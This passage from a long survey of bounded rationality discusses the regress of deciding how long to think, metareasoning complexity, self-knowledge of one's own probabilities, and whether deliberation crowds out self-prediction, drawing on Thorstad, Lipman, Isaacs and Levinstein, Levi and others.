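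Testing would show the director what a second evening of searching adds, which her notes don't record. Under this criterion she would have to try the rule "search for two evenings" every so often, as long as the result claimed for it was better than what she expected to get, and count the lost evening against it. She would learn whether any quick method on her list reliably beats her present one, but not whether this year's combination is the best. An agent could satisfy the criterion forever and still miss the best combination every year if no rule on its list could find it.

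### One decision and the long run

All these guarantees concern an endless series of decisions. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if somebody replaced its prices on the first million days with nonsense. An agent that meets the criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues may bet on the digit of π in its first million rounds, and they acknowledge that it need not value the digit at one half from the beginning. So the theory doesn't strictly imply that someone who faces the choice once should take the 0.6, which was the judgement it was meant to explain.

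The wait can be very long. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n for the ith rule on the list. Suppose the first rule takes a sure 0.6 every time and the tenth would earn 0.9. The tenth rule can't win an auction until its account exceeds 0.6, which takes more than 10²⁵ rounds on this allowance. A larger allowance of 1/(√n × i²) would shorten the wait to about 950 rounds. But the total allowance limits how much the agent can overestimate its rewards, so the change would raise that limit over the first 1,000 rounds from about 0.01 a round to 0.1.

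A defender of this view can say that everyone has past experience to draw on when making a decision. Someone who bets on a digit of π has seen many digits and has learned that unpredictable ones are evenly spread. The director has seen twenty earlier rounds of grants. This is a fair reply where the present case is clearly similar to the earlier ones, and it is the best reason to think the even odds on π are more than a guess. But it does not settle how many earlier cases are enough, or which ones are similar enough to count.

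Oesterheld and colleagues hold that there can be no theory of how an agent should best use, say, ten hours of computing on whatever problem it faces. For any single problem, the best program is again the lucky one that prints the answer at once. A theory could rule out such luck by averaging over many problems, but it would then have to specify the problems and how likely each one is. Bounded optimality leaves those choices to a designer. The auction is much easier to build than a bounded-optimal program, but it is guaranteed to behave sensibly only in the limit. A mathematician could not use either one to decide what odds to accept this afternoon on Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

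## Whether deciding how long to think starts an endless regress

An agent that takes the effort of thinking into account has to estimate how much further thought will help, and making that estimate takes thought too. Some ways of making it are better than others, so the agent might ask how much effort to put into the estimate, and then how much effort to put into answering that question.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, builds the series from the example of a person deciding how much to save for retirement this year. In the simplest description of her problem, D₀, her options are amounts of money. But she can also work out an amount before committing to one, so D₁ adds methods for choosing an amount. She can think about which of those methods to use, so D₂ adds methods for choosing among the methods in D₁. D₃ adds methods for choosing among those in D₂, and so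 on. Each description improves on the one before for the same reason, so there is no obvious place to stop.

The regress argument is older than the study of bounded agents. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that if every intelligent act had to follow an intelligent act of planning, nobody could begin to act.

### When one level pays and the next does not

Suppose the saver could put £2,000 into her pension at once. An online calculator would take up time worth £50 to her and improve the outcome by £300, a net gain of £250. A full financial plan would take up time worth £300 and is equally likely to improve the outcome by £900 or by £100, an average net gain of £200. If she spends a moment comparing the two methods, she will use the calculator and end up £250 better off than if she had saved £2,000 without thinking. Comparing the methods is the first higher level of thinking,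 and here it is worth the time it takes.

At the next level, she could read a guide to learn whether the full plan would bring her £900 or £100. If it would bring £900, she will make the full plan and gain £600 net, £350 more than the calculator would bring. Otherwise she will use the calculator as before. The guide is therefore worth ½ × £350 = £175, so she should not read it if doing so takes up time worth £200.

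She can dismiss all the higher levels in the same way. Thinking about which method to use can at best tell her the right method, and knowing that is worth only £175 on average. If even the cheapest thinking of this kind costs £200, none of it is worthwhile, however many levels it has. The £175 limits the value of this thinking, just as the ceiling of 420 points limited what the director could gain from further search.

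But the saver can show that it is right to stop only because she already knew the cost and benefit of each method, how much the results of the full plan vary, and what the guide would reveal. Finding this out would have been a further investigation, and her calculation leaves out the cost of that. The calculation itself also took a few minutes.

### Three separate worries

An endless series is not always a fault. Every whole number has a successor, and this is not a problem for arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* notes that a regress may count against a theory because it reveals some other defect or because it is objectionable in itself. Thorstad's series raises three different worries, and an answer to one may not resolve the others.

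One worry is that the saver's problem has no complete description. Each description in the series D₀, D₁, D₂, and so on leaves out the ways of choosing among the options it lists, so none covers everything she could do.

Another problem is that a complete description might have no solution, because an infinite set of options need not have a best one. Suppose that acting after n levels of thought were worth 100 − 1/n points, after subtracting any points lost by thinking. Stopping at any level would then be slightly worse than stopping at the next. This problem is much less serious if each level takes away at least some fixed number of points. If thought can gain the saver at most 100 points and each level takes away at least one, she can ignore every level above the hundredth.

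The remaining worry is that no bounded agent faces such a problem, even if the problem can be fully described and solved. Thorstad points out that the effort of solving each Dₙ rises quickly with n, while the benefits of the added detail soon shrink. People planning their pensions do not normally consider endless layers of deliberation.

### Lipman's limit of the hierarchy

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), the economist Barton Lipman set out to show that there is a complete description. He imagines an agent who can have either $100 or f(1) dollars, where f is a complicated formula. For example, f(1) might be 0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 if it is not. The agent can read the formula without knowing its value. Lipman therefore treats the value as uncertain for the agent and, as Hintikka suggested, lets the agent consider states that are in fact logically impossible.

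An agent who is uncertain about f(1) has more than two options, because he can also try to compute it. He may be unsure whether his calculator can handle the number, so he could look for a better algorithm in a book, and he may be unsure which book to buy. Lipman asks whether some set of options already includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about that same set. Let U(O) be the agent's uncertainty about a set of options O, and let D(U(O)) be the set of options he has once we include the ways of resolving it. The regress ends if

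O = D(U(O)),

because another step then adds nothing new. Mathematicians call such a set a fixed point.

The sequence D₀, D₁, D₂, … may not lead to a fixed point, even if we collect all its levels together. A method of deciding might depend on what the agent learns at every level, and so belong to none of them. Lipman therefore adds a level after all the numbered ones, then another after that, and so on, to form a transfinite sequence. He proves that such a sequence always reaches a fixed point if it is long enough, with hardly any assumptions about how the agent sees his options. A fixed point would be trivial for an agent who is certain of everything or has no way to reduce his uncertainty, but the proof covers agents who are uncertain and can reduce their uncertainty by thinking.

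The agent in this model takes the option he perceives as best and does not work through the levels himself. Economists use the sequence to find a full description of his options. Lipman argues that a model has to assume the agent takes the option he perceives as best, since it is hard to explain why someone would see one option as best and take another.

This is a good answer to the charge that a theory of costly thinking contradicts itself, as Lipman intended, but it is less useful to an agent who wants advice. Lipman allows that perceptions may be totally inaccurate, so a saver with an unfounded hunch that calculators are useless would follow his rule perfectly by ignoring them. A fixed point is also only a set of options, and a set that large need not contain a best one. Thorstad thinks it becomes less plausible that anyone faces this problem as the hierarchy extends into the transfinite.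 He accepts that agents need not represent the hierarchy, but an option at a transfinite level seems no more available to the saver than a winning game against Karpov was to the chess novice.

### Whether the levels come to agree

The saver would not need a complete description if all the higher levels led to the same act. Thorstad uses the term "convergence theorem" for a result that identifies an act and a level, and shows that rational choice at any higher level eventually leads to that act. If every level above the third led her to save £3,000, she would not need to decide how high to go.

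Mongin and Walliser (1988) studied the regress in an abstract framework in *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision*, and Mongin (2000) returned to it with a simple model of a firm's decision. According to Thorstad, Mongin found that a solution exists only if the agent's method of deliberation leads to the same act in every state of the world. "Save £3,000 whatever happens" meets this condition, but "Save more if the pension fund has done badly" does not. Since people usually deliberate so that they can act on what they find out, the methods that meet the condition are mostly bad ones.

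Simon and many others had argued that a person can be rational without optimising. Mongin holds that the regress is a significant argument for the converse as well, that a person can optimise without being rational. Mongin had already warned in a 1993 discussion paper that the regress might be "vicious". Lipman, who discovered Mongin and Walliser's work after finishing his own, remarks that their approach and conclusions are quite different from his.

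Mongin grants that his conclusions depend on the assumptions of his model, and one simple firm is a narrow basis for a claim about optimising in general. The saver optimised when she chose the calculator, and she had a good reason not to read the guide. The regress would be a problem for her only if she first had to justify that choice at every higher level of decision.

### What makes it rational to stop

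Jon Elster proposed in 1983 that an agent should at some level stop deliberating and settle for something good enough. Thorstad agrees that she should stop, but says that a solution has to give an argument for stopping. Satisficing does not provide one, because a satisficer needs an aspiration level, an order in which to examine options and a way to adjust her standards, and she can deliberate about each of these too.

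In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, the philosopher Hanti Lin starts from the fact that people do stop deliberating in daily life, and asks what could make stopping rational. Roughly, his answer is that an agent may stop, without having to show that stopping is best, once further deliberation about how to decide is no longer *obviously* better than taking one of the available acts.

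This condition requires much less of the saver than her calculation about the guide did. She doesn't need the figure of £175, only to see no clear advantage in reading the guide. The condition also prevents the regress, which starts only if a choice can't be rational unless the agent has first made a rational choice of how to make it. If Lin is right, stopping can be rational because of the agent's position, whether or not she has decided to stop.

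A case from the philosopher Igor Douven's 2002 work on the rationality of further deliberation shows where this condition needs more detail. Suppose someone chooses the best of the evening plans that have occurred to him, although he could easily think of better ones. Standard decision theory takes his list of options as given, so by its standards there is nothing wrong with his choice. Douven thinks this leaves out something that matters in judging the decision, and that a theory close to the standard one can include it.

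If the man has noticed that he could easily think of better plans, Lin's condition requires him to keep thinking. If he hasn't noticed, more thought is not obviously better *to him*, and the condition seems to excuse him because he was careless. We could instead judge him by what he would have noticed if he had asked himself. But asking himself is another step of deliberation, and we would need to explain why he should have taken it. The best explanation is probably his experience. A person who has planned hundreds of evenings usually senses when his first ideas are poor, without deciding to check. Experience helps less with a choice he has never faced before.

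### Paying to move away from a default

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, think it is a mistake to have the agent reason about its own costs. Let U(π) be the value of a plan π and C(π) the cost of evaluating it. An agent that takes costs into account should maximise U′(π) = U(π) − C(π). But evaluating U′ has costs of its own, so the agent faces the same kind of problem again, and Ortega and colleagues add that the new problem is typically harder. They conclude that an agent cannot fully grasp its own resources for deliberation, although it can still benefit from reasoning about how it thinks.

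Their agent simply looks for the best option until it runs out of resources at a moment it did not foresee. To an outside observer, it then appears to have traded off the quality of its choice against the cost of thinking. The model describes this by how far thinking has moved the agent away from its default. Let Q(x) be the probability that the agent would pick option x without thinking, and P(x) the probability that it picks x after thinking. The model selects the P that maximises

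Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)].

The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures how much P differs from Q, and 1/α is the price of that difference.

Suppose that, by default, the saver would save £2,000 with probability 0.8 and £4,000 with probability 0.2, and that saving £4,000 is one point better. The formula then gives these results.

| α | Probability of saving £4,000 | Average number of draws |
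|---|---|---|
| 0 (no thinking) | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 5.0 |

The last column is for a simple procedure that produces these probabilities without calculating any costs. The saver draws an amount at random with her default odds. If she draws £4,000, she accepts it. If she draws £2,000, she accepts it with probability e^(−α), which is about 5 per cent when α is 3, and otherwise draws again. She has to know that £4,000 is the highest possible amount, because the procedure compares each draw with the maximum. Ortega and colleagues simulated a search of this kind over a million options. The results improved with more searching, but by less and less.

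The model avoids a regress because the saver never chooses how long to search. Ortega and colleagues assume that α sums up all the limits on an agent's thinking. If α is simply a fact about the saver, the model describes how she behaves but gives no basis for saying that she thinks too little about her pension. If she ought to set α higher when more is at stake, she has to decide how much higher, and that decision starts the regress.

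The model also uses an odd measure of cost, which rises with the logarithm of the average number of draws needed to find an acceptable option. A search of a million draws therefore has only twice the cost of a search of a thousand, although it takes a thousand times as long. This measure may suit an agent that can examine many options in parallel, but it doesn't suit a saver who has limited time in the evenings.

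### How hard it is to plan one's thinking

The theory of computation gives a precise form to the claim that reasoning about reasoning is hard. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a newspaper company that receives its orders at midnight and must have delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. It has a standard set of routes for each city and can save money by improving them. Suppose it knows exactly how much any amount of computing time spent on each city will save. The best use of the five hours is to spend three on one city and two on another, which saves 2.5 units. With a sixth hour, the company should instead spend all six on the third city, which saves 4 units.

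Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing up thinking time in this way is NP-complete. They show that a computer can translate any knapsack question into a question of this kind. A director who plans the best use of her thinking time to avoid solving a knapsack problem may therefore have to solve another one.

The problem is no easier when the agent can't predict what its thinking will reveal. In another of their examples, a robot can either dig at one site or not dig, and not digging is worth 1.

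| Site | Chance of metal | Value if found | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| Silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |

With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If there is silver, only gold could be worth more, so it should use the remaining time to test for gold. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. Just choosing the first test is NP-hard for problems of this kind, even when each option has at most one test and can only be worth −1, 0 or 1.

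The best first step can also depend on how many steps will follow. For example, a robot at the edge of a gap may need to find out whether the gap is a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, but if it has time for two, it should start by dropping something into the gap and listening. Conitzer and Sandholm show that planning such tests is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any yes-or-no question a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most experts believe some of these questions are harder than any in NP.

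All these results apply to the worst cases of large problems. The newspaper company can divide five whole hours among three cities in only 21 ways, and could compare them all in a minute. Planning is also easy if each extra hour on a problem saves less than the hour before, because the company can then give each hour to the city where it saves the most. Conitzer and Sandholm note that real algorithms often break this pattern, for instance by preparing for a while before they improve anything.

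Conitzer and Sandholm say explicitly that they are not arguing against metareasoning. Their results show that an agent can't always find the *best* way to use its time, but a rough plan may still serve it well. The results also don't show that each level of reasoning is harder than the one below. The director has about a trillion combinations to choose from, but her only decision about how long to think may be whether to spend another evening on it. Still, an agent that can't easily find the best option shouldn't expect to find the best way of searching easily either. For future work, they suggest topics including fast approximate methods and algorithms for "meta-metareasoning".

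### Rational thinking that leads to an irrational act

Thorstad's second paradox is that an agent who has made a good choice about how to think may still do something that looks irrational. Someone booking a hotel for a conference looks for a room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. She turns down an excellent room at $100 because it is six miles away, and later books a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. If a friend pointed this out, she would probably change her booking. Unlike the director who stopped at 412 points, she had already looked at the better option.

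The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921, writing that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation isn't worth the effort. Most philosophers would rather not say this, and one way to avoid it is to judge an act by the thinking behind it, as Simon did with procedural rationality. If satisficing was a rational way to choose a hotel, the booking was rational too. Thorstad calls this the way of indirection. Some theorists extend it to the regress by finding the best option in Lipman's limit and counting as rational whatever methods and acts follow from it.

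Thorstad objects that this forces a single verdict on things that deserve different ones. He uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Studies he reviews suggest that they have some sense of the risk, since they take longer and feel less sure than they do with a version whose obvious answer is correct. But a person who double-checked every quick answer would waste a lot of effort, so accepting a few wrong ones may be a sensible policy. Thorstad would like to say that such people manage their thinking rationally but reason badly and reach an irrational answer. A theory that passes rationality down from the policy to the reasoning and the answer has to call all three rational.

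Thorstad proposes to judge acts and methods of deliberating separately. Each is rational if it has at least as much expected utility as any alternative of the same kind. The effort of thinking counts against a method but not against booking a particular hotel room, so the shopper's method can be rational even if her booking is irrational. He adds that theorists should usually give the rationality of methods at least as much attention as that of acts.

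Level separation also makes the regress look less threatening. The saver has several problems, such as how much to save and how to work it out, but only as many as she can do something about. Each has its own solution, and nobody has to solve them all together. At the twelfth level, the solution may well be to do nothing. People may deal with the second level by attending to feelings, such as a sense that an answer came too easily. This is a better reply than Lipman's to the worry that no bounded agent faces the problem, but it doesn't settle when the saver should stop thinking. On this view, each question about her thinking has a right answer, but she may be as unable to find it as she is to find the best amount to save.

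### A reply on behalf of judging acts by their deliberation

Those who judge whether an act is rational by the deliberation behind it can object that Thorstad asks too much of the shopper. To see that the room six miles away was better, she would have had to weigh distance against price. Her method excluded that comparison, and Thorstad agrees that the method was rational. Calling her booking irrational would therefore mean criticising her for not knowing the result of a comparison she was right to skip.

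Thorstad thinks it matters that people reverse such choices when someone shows them the error. But a friend who points out the better room gives the shopper the result of a comparison she didn't have to make. Once she has it, keeping her booking would be irrational, but changing it doesn't commit her to thinking that she was irrational before. If you leave your umbrella at home because the forecast is good, and go back for it when you see dark clouds, you haven't admitted to a mistake in your reasoning.

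Thorstad also describes a mother who is so busy working and feeding her children that she borrows more than she can repay, and the family loses its home. He thinks her family can blame her, and infers that she acted irrationally. Many readers will doubt that she deserves blame if she used her attention as well as she could. Her family may still be entitled to be angry, but a person can owe others an apology for causing a disaster without having acted irrationally.

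The reply is less convincing about the bat and the ball, because anyone can check in seconds that a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20 together. A defender can say that whether an answer is rational depends on the reasoning that directly produced it, which was poor in this case even if the policy behind it was good. This gives the same verdicts as Thorstad's theory. But rationality then passes down only one level, from the reasoning to the answer. It can't pass down from the top of Lipman's hierarchy, so the defender needs another response to the regress.

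### What would settle the dispute

Some of the disagreement is about mathematics. If somebody proved that a simple stopping rule always does nearly as well as any amount of planning at higher levels, however much the agent loses by thinking longer, an agent with that rule would have little reason to plan at those levels. It also would not need the figures that the saver happened to have. Russell and Subramanian's sequence of programs for longer and longer deadlines comes close to giving this guarantee for an agent that doesn't know its deadline, but not for one that must decide for itself when to stop. A proof that no good rule exists for realistic problems would support Mongin.

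Experiments could show how many levels are worth using. Researchers could charge people for their time on a series of problems, sell some of them advice about which method to use, and sell others a further guide to which advice to buy. If the further guide rarely covered its price, the regress would matter little in practice for people with such problems. Thorstad says that in most contexts good data exist only up to the level at which people select a method.

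Proofs and experiments seem unlikely to settle how to judge the act itself. Both sides agree that the shopper had a good method, that the other room was better and that she should switch when she learns this. They disagree about whether a rational act is the one supported by all her information or by only as much of it as she had reason to work through. If it is rational to take the £90 instead of betting on the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, the standard for acts must depend on what the agent has worked out. A supporter of level separation can accept this by assigning probabilities to what the agent has not worked out and using them to calculate expected utility. But the shopper had not worked out which room was better, so her booking might then count as rational too.

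## How far an agent can know its own mind and its own coming choice

An agent needs to know something about itself to apply any of these standards. The dinner guest should bring white wine if her probability for chicken is above one half. She can follow that advice reliably only if she can tell whether her probability is above one half. One might think she always can, because nobody is better placed to know what she believes.

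### Changes too small to notice

A condition is luminous if, whenever it holds, the agent can know that it holds. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that hardly any conditions are luminous. His best-known example is a person who feels cold at dawn and warms up so slowly that she never notices a change from one moment to the next. The same argument applies to the dinner guest.

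Suppose that on the way to dinner she recalls things her hosts have said, and her probability for chicken falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in 2,000 steps of 0.0001. At every step she asks herself whether the probability is still above 0.5.

1. At the start, her probability is above one half.
2. If this condition is luminous, she knows that her probability is above one half at every step where it is.
3. She can't tell one step from the next. So if she knows at one step that her probability is above one half, it must still be above one half at the next. Otherwise she would be almost as ready to believe it at the next step, where it would be false, and she would be right at this step only by luck.
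4. Her probability is therefore above one half at every step, including the last, where it is 0.4.

Since the conclusion is false, one of the assumptions must be false, and Williamson rejects luminosity. If he is right, at some steps white wine is the best option by the guest's own probabilities, but she can't know that it is. Isaacs and Levinstein add that he extended the argument to certainty, so she can't always be certain of it either.

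Critics have mostly attacked the third step. In 2008 Selim Berker suggested that believing one feels cold might be part of what it is to feel cold. If so, a person who has thought carefully and concludes that she feels cold can't be mistaken, even when she is about to stop feeling cold. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that this covers only people who have done everything they can to decide how they feel. The guest may have to choose a bottle in a few seconds, before doing all of that.

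The argument matters little in her case. When her probability for chicken is 0.5001, white wine is worth 5.001 and red 4.999, so she loses only 0.002 if she misjudges her own mind and brings red. An agent that misjudges only tiny differences in its beliefs will choose wrongly mainly when its options are almost equally good. Larger mistakes would matter more, and Isaacs and Levinstein think people make them. For example, someone may believe she wants to lose weight more than she wants a snack, then be surprised to find herself eating another cookie.

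### A bet that Jane is sure to lose

Even a little uncertainty about its own mind can harm an agent when the stakes depend on that mind. Isaacs and Levinstein describe an agent, Jane, who gives rain a probability of ½. Someone offers her a bet that wins $2 if it stays dry and loses $1 if it rains. Its expected value is ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = $0.50, so she takes it, and if it rains, she has merely been unlucky.

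Suppose Jane is unsure how likely she thinks rain is. Her probability for rain is ½, but she is only 50% confident that it is ½. Someone offers her a bet that wins $2 if her probability for rain is *not* ½ and loses $1 if it is. The expected value is $0.50, so under standard decision theory she should accept. But her probability is in fact ½, so she is sure to lose $1.

An agent in Jane's decision situation, with exactly her probabilities, utilities and options, could have won the bet on the weather, because it might have stayed dry, but could not have won the bet on her own probability. Isaacs and Levinstein think a rational agent would not take a bet of the second kind. They propose a principle called Anti-Futility, on which a rational agent never chooses A over B if the facts of her decision situation guarantee that A will turn out worse. This is stronger than the usual rule against choosing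 an option that is worse in every possible state. The usual rule allows Jane's bet on her own probability, because the bet wins in states where her probability for rain is different, and she has not ruled those out.

Their remedy is to ignore those states. If D is a full description of the agent's actual decision situation, she should choose the option A with the highest value of

Σ P(s | D) · U(A, s),

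where the sum runs over the possible states s. (This simple version assumes that her choice doesn't affect which state obtains.) Given D, Jane's probability for rain is certainly ½, so the bet on it is worth −$1 and she should decline. Isaacs and Levinstein call theories of this kind "self-confident", because the agent acts as though she were certain of her decision situation, however much she doubts it. For bets on matters unrelated to her decision situation, the advice stays the same.

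They also show that someone can take money from a standard agent without knowing her probabilities. Suppose Jane's probability for rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she is 50 per cent sure of each. Two tickets cost 25 cents each, and each pays $1 if it wins. The "wet" ticket wins if it rains and her probability is 0.4. The "dry" ticket wins if it doesn't rain and her probability is 0.6.

| Jane's actual probability for rain | Ticket | Expected payout by her probabilities | Expected payout given her actual situation |
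|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Wet | 30 cents | 0 |
| 0.6 | Dry | 20 cents | 40 cents |
| 0.4 | Wet | 20 cents | 40 cents |
| 0.4 | Dry | 30 cents | 0 |

Under standard theory, she should buy the ticket that can't win and decline the one that might, whichever probability she has. She then loses 25 cents in every possible state, although her probabilities are coherent. A self-confident agent would buy the other ticket and expect to gain 15 cents.

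Jane is open to this because she doesn't trust her own opinion. When her probability for rain is 0.4, learning that her probability was really 0.6 would not make her think rain any more likely. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that even a rational agent may reasonably distrust her own opinions when she is unsure what they are, since she may know as little about their quality as about the quality of a stranger's.

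### Whether Jane could follow the advice

Jane can't see why she should decline the bet on her own probability unless she knows that this probability is ½, which she doesn't. Frank Jackson, who described the doctor with three drugs, held that a guide to action must in some sense be present to the agent's mind. The self-confident theory violates this requirement. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that, for the chance to win a nickel, their agent would bet her life that her decision situation is what it is. She would probably expect to die and be unable to explain why she took the bet.

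They reply that standard theory doesn't meet the requirement either. Suppose a person's probability for rain is above one half, but she can't tell that it is. Under standard theory, she should still take an even-money bet on rain.

The self-confident theory can even be easier to follow than causal decision theory. Isaacs and Levinstein adapt a case from Andy Egan (2007), in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He is fairly sure that he isn't one, but also that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. He is unsure whether he wants them dead. What causal decision theory recommends depends on whether he does, so he can't tell what it recommends. Under the self-confident theory, he can reason by cases. If he wants them dead, that desire is strong evidence that he is a psychopath, so pressing would probably kill him.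 If he doesn't, he has no reason to press, so he should not press in either case.

The best case for the theory comes from designing agents. Suppose a designer can't make a robot, Hal, certain of his own probabilities. The designer can still program Hal to select actions using his stored probabilities directly, whatever he believes about them. Hal will then decline Jane's bet. This is convincing advice for Hal's designer, but Jane can't rewrite the process that selects her actions, just as the chess novice can't install a better chess program in her brain.

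One might ask why the theory should stop at the agent's decision situation, since an agent could do better still by acting as though certain of its true height, or of everything. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that ordinary decision theory already uses the agent's probabilities, utilities and options, but not its height. They don't object to building an agent whose actions depend on its height. On their view, what matters is which facts an agent's behaviour can depend on, whether or not the agent is aware of them.

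### What remains of the demand for a usable rule

A common complaint against "take the best option" is that the director can't always apply it. If Williamson is right, the same is true of every rival, so requiring that an agent always be able to apply a rule would exclude every rule. A satisficer has to judge whether an option meets her aspiration level, and may be unsure how much she likes it. An agent that weighs the cost of thinking has to consult its own probabilities. Lin's condition for stopping depends on what is obvious to the agent, which may not be obvious.

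A more reasonable requirement is that an agent can usually apply the rule and makes only small mistakes when applying it. The dinner guest's rule meets this requirement, since she goes wrong only when the two wines are almost equally good. "Fund the best combination" does badly on the first part, because the director would usually miss that combination even if she knew her own mind perfectly. "Fund a combination within 2 per cent of a proven ceiling" does much better. The strict view is still not useful to her, even though the lack of luminosity weakens an argument against it.

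### An offer that pays for defying a prediction

An agent could know its beliefs and wants perfectly and still be unable to know what it is about to do. In a simple case from Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent that is a computer program chooses between a safe option, which pays ½, and a contrary option, which pays 1 if the program selects the safe option in this same problem and 0 otherwise. Assume that the agent doesn't choose at random, knows what both options pay, and takes the one that pays more.

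- If the agent takes the safe option, the contrary option pays 1. The agent knows this, so it takes the contrary option instead.
- If the agent takes the contrary option, that option pays 0. The agent knows this, so it takes the safe option instead.

Each supposition contradicts itself, so no agent can meet all the assumptions. The agent has only two options and nothing difficult to compute.

A finite set of options with fixed values always has a best one, but here the value of the contrary option depends on which option the agent takes. The director could face the same problem if a donor had an exact copy of her selection method and offered 50 extra points for any combination except the one it selects. If several affordable combinations are within 50 points of the highest score, another combination will be worth more than whichever one her method selects.

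The contradiction disappears if we drop one of the assumptions. If the agent chooses by flipping a fair coin, and the payment depends on a separate run of its program with its own coin, both options are worth ½ on average and neither choice is a mistake. Alternatively, the agent could value each option by what it would collect by taking that option. The contrary option never pays an agent that takes it, so the safe option is better. The bounded inductive agent of Oesterheld and colleagues learns from its rewards to take the safe option. But if the agent is certain that it will take the safe option, the terms of the offer still imply that the contrary option pays 1. Whether the agent should value that option at 1 or at 0 depends on what it means to ask what *would* happen if the agent did something it is certain not to do.

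People can resist prediction too. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) imagines Bob, who does the opposite of whatever a machine predicts he will do. It argues that if an agent is free to choose, its act can't always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and no randomness in how it decides. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that a predictor facing someone like Bob must either be wrong or keep its prediction from him. A silent observer could still predict Bob perfectly, but Bob can't predict himself perfectly because he would know his own prediction.

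### Whether choosing leaves room for predicting

Some philosophers think that nobody can predict her own choice while she is making it, even if she has no wish to be contrary. The usual slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of this view. On the weak version, a person who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1, and on the strong version she doesn't give them probabilities at all.

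Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong thesis in 1977 with an argument about bets. Suppose staying at home is worth £4 more to someone than going to the cinema. A bet that she will go costs £10 and pays £15 if she does. The £5 gain exceeds the £4 she loses by going out, so she takes the bet and goes. A bet that costs £4 and pays £6 has the same odds but would gain her only £2, so she refuses it and stays at home. If she had a probability for going, the odds should determine whether she accepts a bet on it. But her decision depends only on the gain, so Spohn concludes that she has no such probability.

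Isaac Levi's argument starts from the weak thesis. Suppose a person prefers a walk to a film, and someone offers her a bet that pays £10 if she walks. She can take the bet and then walk, so she should be willing to pay anything up to £10 for it. If we measure her probability of walking by the price she would pay, it is 1. By the weak thesis, the film is then no longer an option for her. The same reasoning removes every option worse than the best, so a rule of rational choice would have nothing left to exclude. To avoid this, Levi denies that she has probabilities for her options. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adds that she could coherently have them but couldn't use them to calculate expected values, so they wouldn't help her deliberate.

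Rabinowicz thinks both arguments fail. Spohn's argument assumes the person is certain she will go to the cinema if she takes the bet, so it relies on a prediction of her own choice. If we assume only that the offer makes her more likely to go, the argument also rules out probabilities for things she will decide next year, and Levi himself allows those.

Rabinowicz points out, against Levi, that someone may gladly pay £10 for the bet together with the walk and still not want the bet by itself. Similarly, a driver behind a slow lorry may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he isn't sure he will change lanes. Levi answers that the person controls both choices and makes them together, so there is no doubt that she will walk. If she considers the bet on its own, she is no longer deliberating about the walk.

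This answer shows that such a bet can't measure her probability for walking while she is deciding, because the bet itself changes that probability. It doesn't show that she has no probability for walking. Liu and Price (2019) report in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that Rabinowicz draws the same conclusion.

James Joyce also rejects Levi's thesis. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he argues that people who are deliberating are free to believe what they want about their own acts, because these beliefs are so closely tied to the causes of the acts that they can create evidence strong enough to outweigh what past behaviour suggests. If the director usually gives in to her persuasive colleague, her record is evidence that she will do so again, but a firm decision to resist is evidence that she won't. Joyce holds that she may ignore the record while she makes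 up her mind.

Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. Joyce uses "belief" about one's own act for what others would call an intention, and neither thinks that an agent must consult evidence about her likely choice before making it. Liu and Price compare this to being asked whether you believe it is raining. You answer by thinking about the weather and not about your mind, and in the same way you answer a question about what you are going to do by thinking about what to do. They also imagine a phone assistant that keeps estimates of what its owner will do next. If we count the owner and the phone as one agent, that agent has probabilities for its options even while it deliberates.

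Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, argues that if Levi is right, a person's probabilities have gaps every time she deliberates rationally, which would threaten much of the standard theory. The usual definition of P(B | A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), which requires a probability for A, and decision theorists often let A be an option. Levi accepts this consequence and therefore rejects Jeffrey's version of decision theory. Rabinowicz suggests, as a compromise, that a person can have a probability for an outcome given an option without having one for the option itself.

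Vavova, replying to Hájek, takes the thesis to be about what it is rational to *take into account*, while Hájek takes it to be about which probabilities a person can rationally have. The director could believe with probability 0.8 that she will yield to her colleague and still refuse to treat that as a reason to yield. This position seems the most sensible, and it fits what Joyce says about ignoring one's record.

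If an ideal agent is certain which option is best and certain that it will choose rationally, it is certain what it will do. The weak thesis implies that it then has no choice left to make. Anyone who accepts both the weak thesis and the standard model therefore has to allow the ideal agent to be uncertain that it will choose rationally.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

If an agent knows what it will do, it may be unable to evaluate the alternatives. The formula for expected utility uses P(O | A), the probability of an outcome given an option, which is defined as P(A and O) / P(A). If the agent is certain that it won't take A, both P(A and O) and P(A) are 0, so P(O | A) is undefined.

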